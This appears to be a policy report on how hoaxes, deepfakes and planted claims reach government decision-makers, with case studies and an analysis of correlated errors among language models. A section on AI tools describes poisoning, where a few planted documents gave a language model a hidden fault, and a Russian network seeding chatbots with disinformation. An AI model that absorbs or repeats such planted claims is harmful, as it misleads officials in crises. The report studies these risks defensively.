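The Pentagon also hopes that AI will close gaps like this one. Software that could search both systems and had access to the analyst's note might have put it next to the target entry before the strike, but a planner would still have had to read the warning. The senators asked the inspectors general to examine the strike and find out whether other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting have gone undisclosed.

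## How false material from outside reaches decision-makers

Falsehoods from outside can lead a government into serious mistakes even when its own tools work perfectly. There are four main routes. An impostor can deceive an official directly. Analysts can accept a forged picture, document or news story as evidence. An AI tool can repeat a planted claim found online or learned from its training text. And a falsehood that no official believes can still anger the public enough to limit a leader's choices. Only the route through AI tools is new. The other three affected governments long before generative AI, so older cases provide a baseline for judging what it has changed.

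### The call to Pakistan's president

On the evening of 28 November 2008, two days into a terrorist attack on Mumbai that India blamed on Pakistani militants, a man telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He introduced himself as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story a week later, staff normally note who is calling and why, check with the foreign ministry and the high commission (the equivalent of an embassy), and only then ring back. Zardari's staff skipped these checks because of the tension and put the man through. The caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan moved at once against the people behind the attack.

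The president had heard the threat himself, so the false report carried his authority and no analyst had a chance to stop it before it reached him. Pakistan put its air force on its highest alert, and fighter jets patrolled over Islamabad and Rawalpindi with live ammunition. A senior security official talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. The government also sent a plane to Delhi to fetch its foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who had spoken to the real Mukherjee that Friday and found him cordial. Asking Qureshi about that conversation might have raised doubts within minutes.

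The alarm lasted about 24 hours. Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, phoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night, and he denied making the call attributed to him. Calm returned by late Saturday evening. A diplomat who knew about the exchanges confirmed the newspaper's account to Reuters, and RFE/RL carried the Reuters report.

Pakistani officials thought they had confirmed that the call was genuine. The information minister, Sherry Rehman, said it had come from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian foreign ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2008). A year later, investigators told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in prison over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and that he had used a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card. They said he had first called Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari. The Indian operator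 promised that the minister would be in touch, and officials there began to verify the call. The investigators concluded that the call Pakistan had traced to the Indian ministry was part of this check. If they were right, Pakistan mistook India's attempt to verify one hoax call for proof that another was genuine. The army's spokesman did not believe the report, and the investigators were anonymous, so the caller's identity is less certain than the alert.

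The same hoax caller apparently tried three governments. Indian and American checks stopped him, but Pakistani staff skipped theirs, and Pakistan prepared for war. *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (The Financial Express, 2008) quotes Mukherjee as finding it "worrying" that a neighbour might even consider acting on such a call. Mukherjee also said he had spoken to Zardari only once before, in May. Zardari therefore had little chance of noticing that the voice wasn't Mukherjee's.

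### What voice cloning changes

Voice cloning weakens the protection an official gets from knowing the supposed caller well. In May 2026 Deividas Matulionis, the Lithuanian president's security adviser, took a call from someone posing as Rustem Umerov, the secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. Matulionis, who knows Umerov, said afterwards that he had been "almost convinced" and that the caller had apparently used AI to imitate Umerov's voice, according to Lrytas' *Russian provocateurs deceived Nausėda's advisor* (2026). Two Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus published a recording, though Matulionis suspected that Russian intelligence was involved. Drones had been straying into Lithuanian airspace, and that month the authorities declared a red alert around the capital, so he might well have expected a call from Ukraine's security chief.

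Matulionis told the caller that Lithuania did not hold Ukraine responsible for the drones and that it planned to strengthen its air defences with help from Ukrainian specialists. According to Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026), he said he gave away no secrets, and the Lithuanians later checked with their real Ukrainian counterparts. They had at first thought the phone number was right, but only its last four digits were genuine. The Estonian president's security adviser also confirmed taking a call from a fake Umerov, according to razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*. Neither government is known to have acted differently because of the calls, but the callers got information and a recording they could use to embarrass both countries.

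The best-known American case was less successful. In July 2025 the State Department warned its embassies that someone posing as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had tried to contact at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor. The impostor used text messages, the messaging app Signal and, according to Goldman (2025), voicemails in an AI-generated copy of Rubio's voice. An official told Lee (2025) that the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". Earlier that year somebody had impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, apparently after getting the contacts from her personal phone.

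Contacts stolen in one deception can make the next more believable. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces such impersonations back to 2023 and describes how they usually proceed. The impostor opens with a subject the target knows well, moves the conversation to an encrypted app, and then asks for something such as money, an introduction, or a code that gives access to the target's contact list. Some impostors ask about trade and security negotiations, which suggests that at least a few want to know what governments are planning.

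People are poor at telling cloned voices from real ones. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised a clone as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

A live video call is weaker proof of identity than it once was. In September 2024 Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with a man who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin ended the call because the questions were out of character. In May 2026 the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) described a fake meeting with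 deepfakes of the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and other officials from Singapore and abroad. The pretext was the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, and a businessman lost more than S$4.9 million, according to SUTD's *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister's Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026). These criminals wanted money, but an official expecting an emergency meeting about Hormuz might have joined the same call.

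The defence against hoax calls has hardly changed since 2008. The FBI tells people to find a number for the supposed caller independently and ring it, which is roughly what Zardari's staff failed to do. Voice cloning doesn't defeat this check, but a leader in a crisis may be unwilling to take the time to ring back.

### Forged evidence

Forged evidence normally has to get past more people than an impostor does. Somebody posts a picture or a story, other accounts and news outlets repeat it, an analyst who monitors public sources picks it up, and it enters an assessment alongside genuine reports. Each step tends to remove some of the information about where the item came from. An analyst who finds a picture in the tenth outlet to carry it may not know that all ten got it from one anonymous account.

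Officials sometimes respond to false reports without going through analysts. On 20 December 2016, a website called AWD News published a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan "with a nuclear attack" if it sent troops to Syria. Three days later, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, answered on Twitter: "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too" (Geo News, 2016). Israel's defence ministry replied on 24 December that the reports were entirely false.

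Asif could have caught the mistake by reading past the headline. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out that the headline attributed the threat to Israel's defence minister, but the first paragraph attributed it to Moshe Ya'alon, a former one. Ya'alon had left office in May. No report suggests that Pakistan moved any forces, but a public nuclear warning from a defence minister is serious in itself. The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel* (2018) reported that an analyst at the security company FireEye had linked AWD News to an Iranian influence operation. It is unknown whether the operators had hoped for a reaction from Pakistan.

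Another Pakistani minister made a similar mistake in May 2025, after four days of fighting between India and Pakistan. Ishaq Dar, the foreign minister, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called the Pakistan Air Force the undisputed king of the skies. There was no such article, and the front page he was quoting appears to be AI-generated, according to Geo News' *Fact-Check: True. Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* reports that the newspaper confirmed the headline was not in its archives. The picture also contained jumbled text of the kind image generators produce. Dar used it to support the claim that Pakistan had shot down six Indian jets without damage to any of its own. The case shows that a crude forgery can reach a foreign minister, but it is weak evidence that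 one can change a decision, because Dar was giving a speech rather than making a decision and presumably believed the claim before he saw the fake.

Most of the other fakes from that conflict seem to have reached only the public and the press. In one deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two aircraft. The investigative group Bellingcat counted about 700,000 views, and several Indian news outlets reported the admission as real. There is no public sign that India's government relied on it. Much of the false material was old footage or video game clips that people reposted with new captions, which required no AI.

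The next wars brought more synthetic material. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify found that the three most-viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views between them. Early in the 2026 war, the *Tehran Times*, an Iranian newspaper close to the state, posted before-and-after satellite pictures of an American radar site in Qatar that Iran had supposedly destroyed. The news agency AFP found that someone had used AI to alter an older image of a US base in Bahrain. A row of parked cars stood in the same places in both pictures. The US government would have known whether its own radar was still standing, but a neighbouring state deciding whether to keep hosting American forces might have found it harder to tell.

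People tend to treat satellite pictures as measurements, so fake ones deserve particular attention. A government with its own satellites can photograph the place again, and one that buys images directly from the company that took them at least knows where they came from. The danger is greatest for a government that can do neither in time, or whose analysts copy a picture from social media because it is already there.

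Close inspection is an unreliable way to spot fakes. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, combined the results of 56 studies and found that people classified material correctly about 56 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Detection software does well on the fakes researchers use to develop it but much worse on others. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On the standard measure of how well a detector separates fake from real, freely available models scored about 50 per cent lower for video than on older test sets, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic specialists. Generators and detectors have both improved since, but users cannot tell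 from a detector's output whether it has fallen behind.

Suppose analysts collect 1,000 clips on the first day of a crisis and 100 are fake. Their detector catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine clips. It will flag 80 fakes and 90 genuine clips, and miss 20 fakes. If the analysts discard every flagged clip, they will lose more genuine clips than fakes. They still have to find out where a clip came from and whether anyone else filmed the same event.

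### Planted claims in AI tools

People often check a suspicious claim by searching online, and a propagandist can plant false material in the results beforehand. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, gave the example of a false story that the United States had moved nuclear weapons from Turkey to Romania. A search for "Romania nuclear weapons" returned the false story at the top of the results, above a smaller number of denials. People reading search results can at least see that some pages disagree, whereas a chatbot may draw on the same pages and give its user a single answer.

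A planted claim can enter a chatbot's answer in two ways. When the chatbot searches the web, it may retrieve a page containing the claim and summarise it. If it cites the page, the user can check the source, and the developer can block the site. The claim may also have been in the model's training text. The model can then repeat it without searching, which leaves the user no source to check, and the developer may need to train the model further to remove it. Deliberately placing material where AI systems will learn from it or retrieve it is called poisoning. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed in 2025 that a small number of planted documents could give a language model a hidden fault, and that larger models needed hardly any more. The fault was harmless (the model produced gibberish), so the experiment does not show that planting a particular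 political belief would be as easy.

The most studied attempt is a group of Russian websites known as the Pravda network. They republish pro-Kremlin material in enormous quantities but have few human readers, so researchers suspect the sites are meant to be read by software. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated them in 33 per cent of answers. In a broader NewsGuard test that August, leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. Part of the rise therefore seems to come from the tendency to guess that Kalai and colleagues described.

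*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) reports a much lower figure than NewsGuard's. When four chatbots were asked about Russian disinformation, 5 per cent of their answers repeated it and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. The difference is partly due to NewsGuard's method, which uses claims already known to be circulating and includes some questions that assume the claim is true or ask for help in spreading it. An analyst asking neutral questions would probably receive false claims less often than NewsGuard did. Both studies also tested models that companies have since replaced, so neither figure is much of a guide to a particular product in late 2026.

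Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots cited Pravda sites mostly when reliable sources had published little on a topic, a situation researchers call a data void. The first hours of a crisis are a data void almost by definition, because reporters have not arrived, officials are saying nothing, and the few pages that mention the event may come from people who prepared them in advance. Chatbots may therefore be least accurate about events that have just happened, even if they are accurate about older ones.

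Chatbots also made similar mistakes without any sign that somebody had planted the answer. During the India–Pakistan fighting of 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to identify videos. AFP reported that Grok misidentified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Nur Khan, a Pakistani air base near the capital. India did strike Nur Khan during the conflict, so a second source confirming the strike would have seemed to confirm the video too.

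No public case clearly shows a government acting on a planted claim that reached it through a chatbot, though the report about the Chinese ship may have been one.

### When the public believes it

A falsehood can also constrain leaders who know it is false. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a threat and then backing down. A convincing fake film of an atrocity could make restraint more damaging in much the same way, even for a leader who has threatened nothing. Denying that the film is real may not help much if the evidence against it is secret, or if the denial sounds like an excuse for weakness.

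The closest parallel comes from the Gulf, where false quotations attributed to Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, appeared on the state news agency's website early on 24 May 2017. They had him calling Iran an "Islamic power" and praising Hamas, both inflammatory in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Qatar sent alerts within 45 minutes that the information was false, but Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting it. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media at once, and on 5 June they cut diplomatic and trade ties.

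These governments acted on the quotations, but at least one of them probably knew they were false. *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, the Independent's reprint of a *Washington Post* report, says that senior members of the UAE government discussed the plan the day before the hack, according to US intelligence officials, and that the UAE denied any role. *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the quotations a pretext for the blockade. That seems more likely than that the leaders were fooled, because the same governments had quarrelled with Qatar over the same issues since at least 2013 and had 12 days to check the quotations. Even without fooling the leaders, the quotations gave them a public justification, and once state television had run the story for days, a leader who wanted to compromise would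 have had to explain why.

Better fakes would make such a pretext harder to disprove. The hackers in 2017 used only text, but today they could also fake the emir's voice and face. It is less clear how much public feeling constrains a leader. In May 2025 several Indian television channels falsely reported that the navy had attacked the port of Karachi. Viewers who believed such reports had reason to expect a victory. When India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced a ceasefire with Pakistan on 10 May, he received so much abuse online that he restricted access to his X account. It is unclear how much of the anger came from the false reports, but the anger did not stop the ceasefire.

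### Do secret sources protect leaders?

Sceptics of the threat from AI can make a good case from this record. Presidents and prime ministers have satellites, intercepted communications and embassies, so they don't have to rely on social media to learn about a war. Officials recognised the fake Rubio as an impostor. The falsehoods that most influenced governments, in 2008 and 2017, needed only a telephone and a hacked website. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that fears about generative AI are overblown, partly because false content was already plentiful and easy to produce, so adding more changes little. The Internet Governance Project studied false claims about nuclear emergencies at Fukushima in Japan and the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. It found that AI was not central to producing or spreading them, and that the lack of transparent, independent fact-checkers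 mattered more. However, that study predates much of the improvement in image and voice generation.

Some warnings go well beyond the evidence. *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, introduces a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that connects the flood of AI-generated text and images to the risk of nuclear war. An extract in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* claims that synthetic content already shapes crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence", but no public case supports this. Erin Dumbacher argues more carefully in *Foreign Affairs*. According to Detector Media's summary, *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*, she warns that even a few minutes of false information could have irreversible effects in a nuclear confrontation,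 and wants direct human involvement in every decision to use nuclear weapons. That would guard against a machine's mistake, but it would do much less against a deepfake, which is meant to deceive the person deciding.

The sceptics' argument is strongest for things that a sensor can observe. A satellite can show whether a radar site is intact, but not whether a minister meant a threat. In 2008 neither Pakistan's air force nor its powerful intelligence service could rule out the Indian strike that the caller had just threatened. If Pakistani radar operators saw nothing unusual, they would have seen the same before a surprise attack. Impersonators mostly make claims about intentions, on which governments often have little secret intelligence.

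False material from public sources can also enter classified reports. The US intelligence agencies' open-source strategy for 2024 to 2026 describes publicly and commercially available information as the source of "first resort". In the ship case, the chatbot mixed such information with intercepts. As agencies rely more on open sources, planted claims have more ways into classified reports, where readers may assume they came from better sources.

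In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Honolulu that simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. His staff had played jokes on him with deepfakes that an outsider probably could not have recognised as fake. He also expected adversaries to use AI agents to access and alter government data and intelligence. A successful attack of that kind would be worse than a fake on social media, because the altered material's provenance record would point to a trusted official database.

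Bradley's warning is best read as an informed forecast from someone who depends on these systems. He described no operation that a fake had misdirected, and he has an interest in funding for data protection. But he is not hostile to AI, and in the same speech he credited faster, AI-enabled intelligence with making new kinds of mission possible. He gave the rescue of a downed F-15 pilot in April as an example of the coordination this requires.

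The shortage of known cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because governments rarely announce that someone has fooled them. The public learned of the 2008 call from a newspaper, of Matulionis's from the pranksters, and of the Chinese ship from anonymous officials months afterwards. Attempts that officials quietly stopped also go unreported, so no one can calculate a success rate from the known cases. In the United States, the offices that looked for foreign deception have closed, including the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center under the director of national intelligence. A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that analysts elsewhere in government had also become less likely to report what they noticed, because doing so was "not going to be a career-enhancing move".

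## Why agreement between sources can mislead

People usually guard against a chatbot's mistake or a planted claim by looking for a second source, which intelligence agencies call corroboration. This works because two sources that err for unrelated reasons seldom make the same mistake about the same event, but it fails when the second source got its information from the first. Robert McNamara in 1964 and Pakistan's officials in 2008 both found the confirmation they looked for, but in each case it probably came from the same mistake or hoax as the original report.

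Correlated error is the tendency of different sources or models to make the same mistake on the same case. In intelligence work, it often takes the form of circular reporting, in which analysts receive one claim through several channels and mistake it for several independent claims.

### What a second report is worth

Suppose that a threat is real in one case in 1,000. A warning system reports 90 per cent of real threats, and it also wrongly reports a threat in 1 per cent of the cases where there is none. In 100,000 cases there will be 100 real threats, of which the system reports 90, and 99,900 harmless cases, of which it reports 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 reports are right, so one report makes the threat about 8 per cent likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

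P(threat | report) = (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

A second system with the same error rates examines the 1,089 reported cases. If its errors are independent of the first system's, it confirms 81 of the 90 real threats and about 10 of the 999 false alarms. A threat reported by both systems is therefore about 89 per cent likely to be real (81 out of 91).

Now suppose that the second system copies the first 60 per cent of the time and otherwise judges independently. It confirms a real threat with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, and a false alarm with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.604. Both systems then report 86 real threats and 603 false alarms, and the threat is only about 12.5 per cent likely. Much less copying than that does serious harm:

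| How often the second system copies | Real threats both report | False alarms both report | Chance the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 1% of the time | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| 10% of the time | 82 | 109 | 43% |
| 60% of the time | 86 | 603 | 12.5% |
| Always | 90 | 999 | 8% |

The damage is so large because an independent second report would rule out nearly all the false alarms, while a copy rules out none. In the 60 per cent case, about 95 per cent of the agreeing reports are copies. If an official could find out which kind of report had arrived, the estimated chance that the alarm is real would change from 12.5 per cent to 89 per cent for an independent report, or to 8 per cent for a copy. A record of where the second report came from can therefore be worth more than a third report.

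Disagreement between the two systems is as informative as it would be if the second never copied the first. If the first system reports a threat and the second finds none, the second did not copy that result, so the probability of a threat drops to about 0.9 per cent however often the second system copies.

The example assumes that officials know how rare the threat is, that both systems have the same error rates, and that copying is equally common whether the first report is right or wrong. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. The example also doesn't establish how likely a threat must be before a government should act.

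### How often language models are wrong together

Language models can make the same mistakes without copying each other's answers directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if models chose among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

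This 60 per cent covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is unrelated to the copying rate in the example above. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

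*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a group of models is worth when their errors are correlated. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to checking a summary against its source. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected of independent models of the same quality.

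An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human readers. Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But ambiguity does not explain the whole gap, because the same calculation for human readers gave between four and six votes.

A majority vote among AI models can reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted a model that had answered correctly.

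Comparing models in pairs can understate how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems. The estimate based on correlations between pairs was 2.3 per cent. All the models failed on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Still, an agency that had tested its models two at a time would have underestimated the risk of them all failing together.

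*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation arises because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome, so even two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. However, all three models also overestimated the chance that the event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. In a crisis, three models with this bias could all overstate the chance of an attack.

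Numerical estimates have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough estimates of quantities. At that rate, averaging 30 estimates reduces error less than averaging two independent ones.

Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases. Newer models would do much better on these questions, but a repeated answer from any model mainly shows that the model is consistent.

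### Why separate models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so a common mistake there can reach every model. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among models from the same company or with the same underlying design. Some links are hard to see from outside. The study found no publicly stated connection between a Google model and one from a company called Writer, yet the two gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

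Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this practice among the likely causes of shared error, along with common methods of turning a raw model into a helpful assistant. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's mistakes, even if different companies built the two.

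Models also take in each other's output after training. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9 per cent of US news articles, and predicts that AI agents will increasingly rely on information from other agents. Circular reporting can therefore happen without any person involved. If a chatbot invents a troop movement and a website publishes it, a second chatbot may find the page and cite it as a source.

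Two models can also make the same error because they read the same false document. In a data void, such as the first hours of a crisis, every chatbot that searches the web may find the same planted page, and differences in how the chatbots were trained then offer little protection.

A human reviewer may not be fully independent either. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT appeared followed a similar pattern across topics to the models' errors, and suggests that the models learned people's existing biases. The comparison covers only five broad topics, so it is weak evidence. If Spiro is right, a human reviewer will often find a model's mistakes plausible.

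### How one informant became many sources

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. In earlier estimates, they had said only that it could have them. They changed their judgment largely because of one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who described mobile factories that made biological agents. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, whom German intelligence had noticed at a refugee centre in 1999.

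The Americans could not question Curveball themselves. The foreign intelligence service handling him passed what he said to a branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent other agencies almost 100 reports of his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. A US presidential commission that investigated the failure reported in 2005 that the branch had never tried to establish whether he was truthful, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should judge that. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible.

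Intelligence officials stated the claim with more certainty as it spread. In December 2000, an intelligence report attributed the claim to "a single source" and said the agencies could not confirm it. By October 2001, CIA analysts had judged that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. In September 2002, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed the mobile factories.

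The October 2002 estimate attributed the mobile factories to several sources. These were Curveball and three others, who had supplied one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using it again by July. Another of the three took back his account in 2003. Readers of the estimate could not tell that nearly all the evidence came from Curveball.

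Curveball also affected judgements about weapons he had never mentioned. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* cites the commission's findings on this, including a senior chemical weapons analyst's statement that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq had little in the way of a chemical programme. Curveball's story pushed them back, since a country hiding biological weapons would probably be hiding chemical ones too. The two conclusions then seemed to support each other, although the chemical one partly rested on the biological one.

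Even the satellite evidence was less independent than it seemed. Analysts saw more activity at Iraqi ammunition depots in 2002 and interpreted it as the movement of chemical weapons. They did not know that the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites. Much of the apparent increase may therefore have come from taking more photographs.

Some officials had good reasons for doubt. In 2001, two foreign services noticed that a wall blocked the route the mobile factories supposedly took. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In autumn 2002, a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief that the source might be a fabricator. The chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had plenty of other evidence, and he later said he could not imagine that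 Curveball was "it".

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used the story at the United Nations in February 2003, and officials still dispute who had received the warnings by then. The CIA did not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion. He could not explain the wall, and the agencies withdrew his reports. Investigators in Iraq found no mobile weapons factories.

Apart from the repetition, analysts had reason to start from a fairly high probability that Iraq had biological weapons, because it had made them before 1991 and hidden them from inspectors. But the 100 reports all came from Curveball, so they gave analysts little new information about the central question of whether he was lying.

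AI had no part in this, but it could make a similar case harder to spot. If four offices ask a model to summarise the same report, they may get four differently worded texts, and a reader who looks for repeated phrases will not see that they share a source. Before the war, analysts often could not tell whether several CIA reports came from the same person. Software could also help with this problem by attaching a source number to every claim, so that it could count informants as well as reports.

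### When governments consult the same models

Allied intelligence services added to the false agreement about Iraq by sharing reports, and even analysis, without saying who the informants were. Several governments seemed to have reached the same view independently, but they had partly relied on the same people.

Shared AI models could have a similar effect even if the allies exchanged no reports beforehand. Suppose three allied governments each ask a commercial chatbot whether an adversary's exercise is cover for an invasion, and all three chatbots overestimate the danger. When officials compare their national assessments, they will find that all three agree. They may never learn that similar models shaped all three, because analysts need not name the tools they used to write them.

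Agreement can also mislead inside one government, if an analyst drafts a report with one model and a reviewer checks it with a similar one. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once led Project Maven, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that an error in one AI system can spread through the military systems connected to it. He is particularly worried that output from language models outside the nuclear command system may feed into nuclear planning without anyone saying so. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

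The public record does not show which governments use which models for intelligence assessments, or how much weight they give them, so disclosure would be a start. The closest evidence comes from other fields and is mixed. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research which found that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, which would be consistent with many investors relying on the same few models. Spiro looked for a similar effect among forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus and did not find one, but the test was too small to detect a modest influence. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them, whereas a tired official with no forecasting record might defer.

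### When a second model does help

Consulting a second model can still help, since even nine models that provide only two votes' worth of information provide more than one model does. Chen found that a varied set of models beat repeated answers from a single model when quality was similar. Some pairs may also be much more independent than the averages suggest. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of several other models averaged 0.90. The 0.12 figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.74 that Spiro found for older versions of the same two models. The most likely explanation is that independence depends on the task and on how researchers measure it, so a good result on one kind of question may not apply to another.

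AI models bought from different companies can still make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families did not restore independence when every model received the same instructions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) helps to explain why the gain from mixing is small. If two models each accept a fraction *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *r*, the probability that both accept the same false claim is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10 per cent, that is 1 per cent if the models are independent and 3.7 per cent if the correlation is 0.3. In one of the paper's tests, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. A more accurate second model would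 often help more than a less similar one.

Using different evidence should help more than either. A model that reads intercepted messages and one that counts vehicles in satellite pictures are unlikely to make the same mistake, unless somebody has told both what to look for. For the Chinese ship, the port's loading records would have been a better check than a second chatbot reading the same manifest. Agencies can also use several models mainly to find disagreements, since a disagreement is informative even if the models usually make the same mistakes. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes that when a panel of models has a record of approving the same false claims, its approval should trigger a check against outside evidence.

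Before relying on agreement between models, an agency needs to show that they fail independently. It could start by testing them on questions that resemble its own work and have known answers. Any two models will fail together on hard questions, so Kuai and colleagues compare the number of joint failures with the number expected from each model's own record at that level of difficulty. They give most weight to failures on easy questions, and also check whether the models choose the same wrong answer more often than that answer's general appeal would explain. By giving less weight to models whose failures overlapped, they made a panel 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote. Chen's result suggests that the agency should also count how often all the models fail on the same question.

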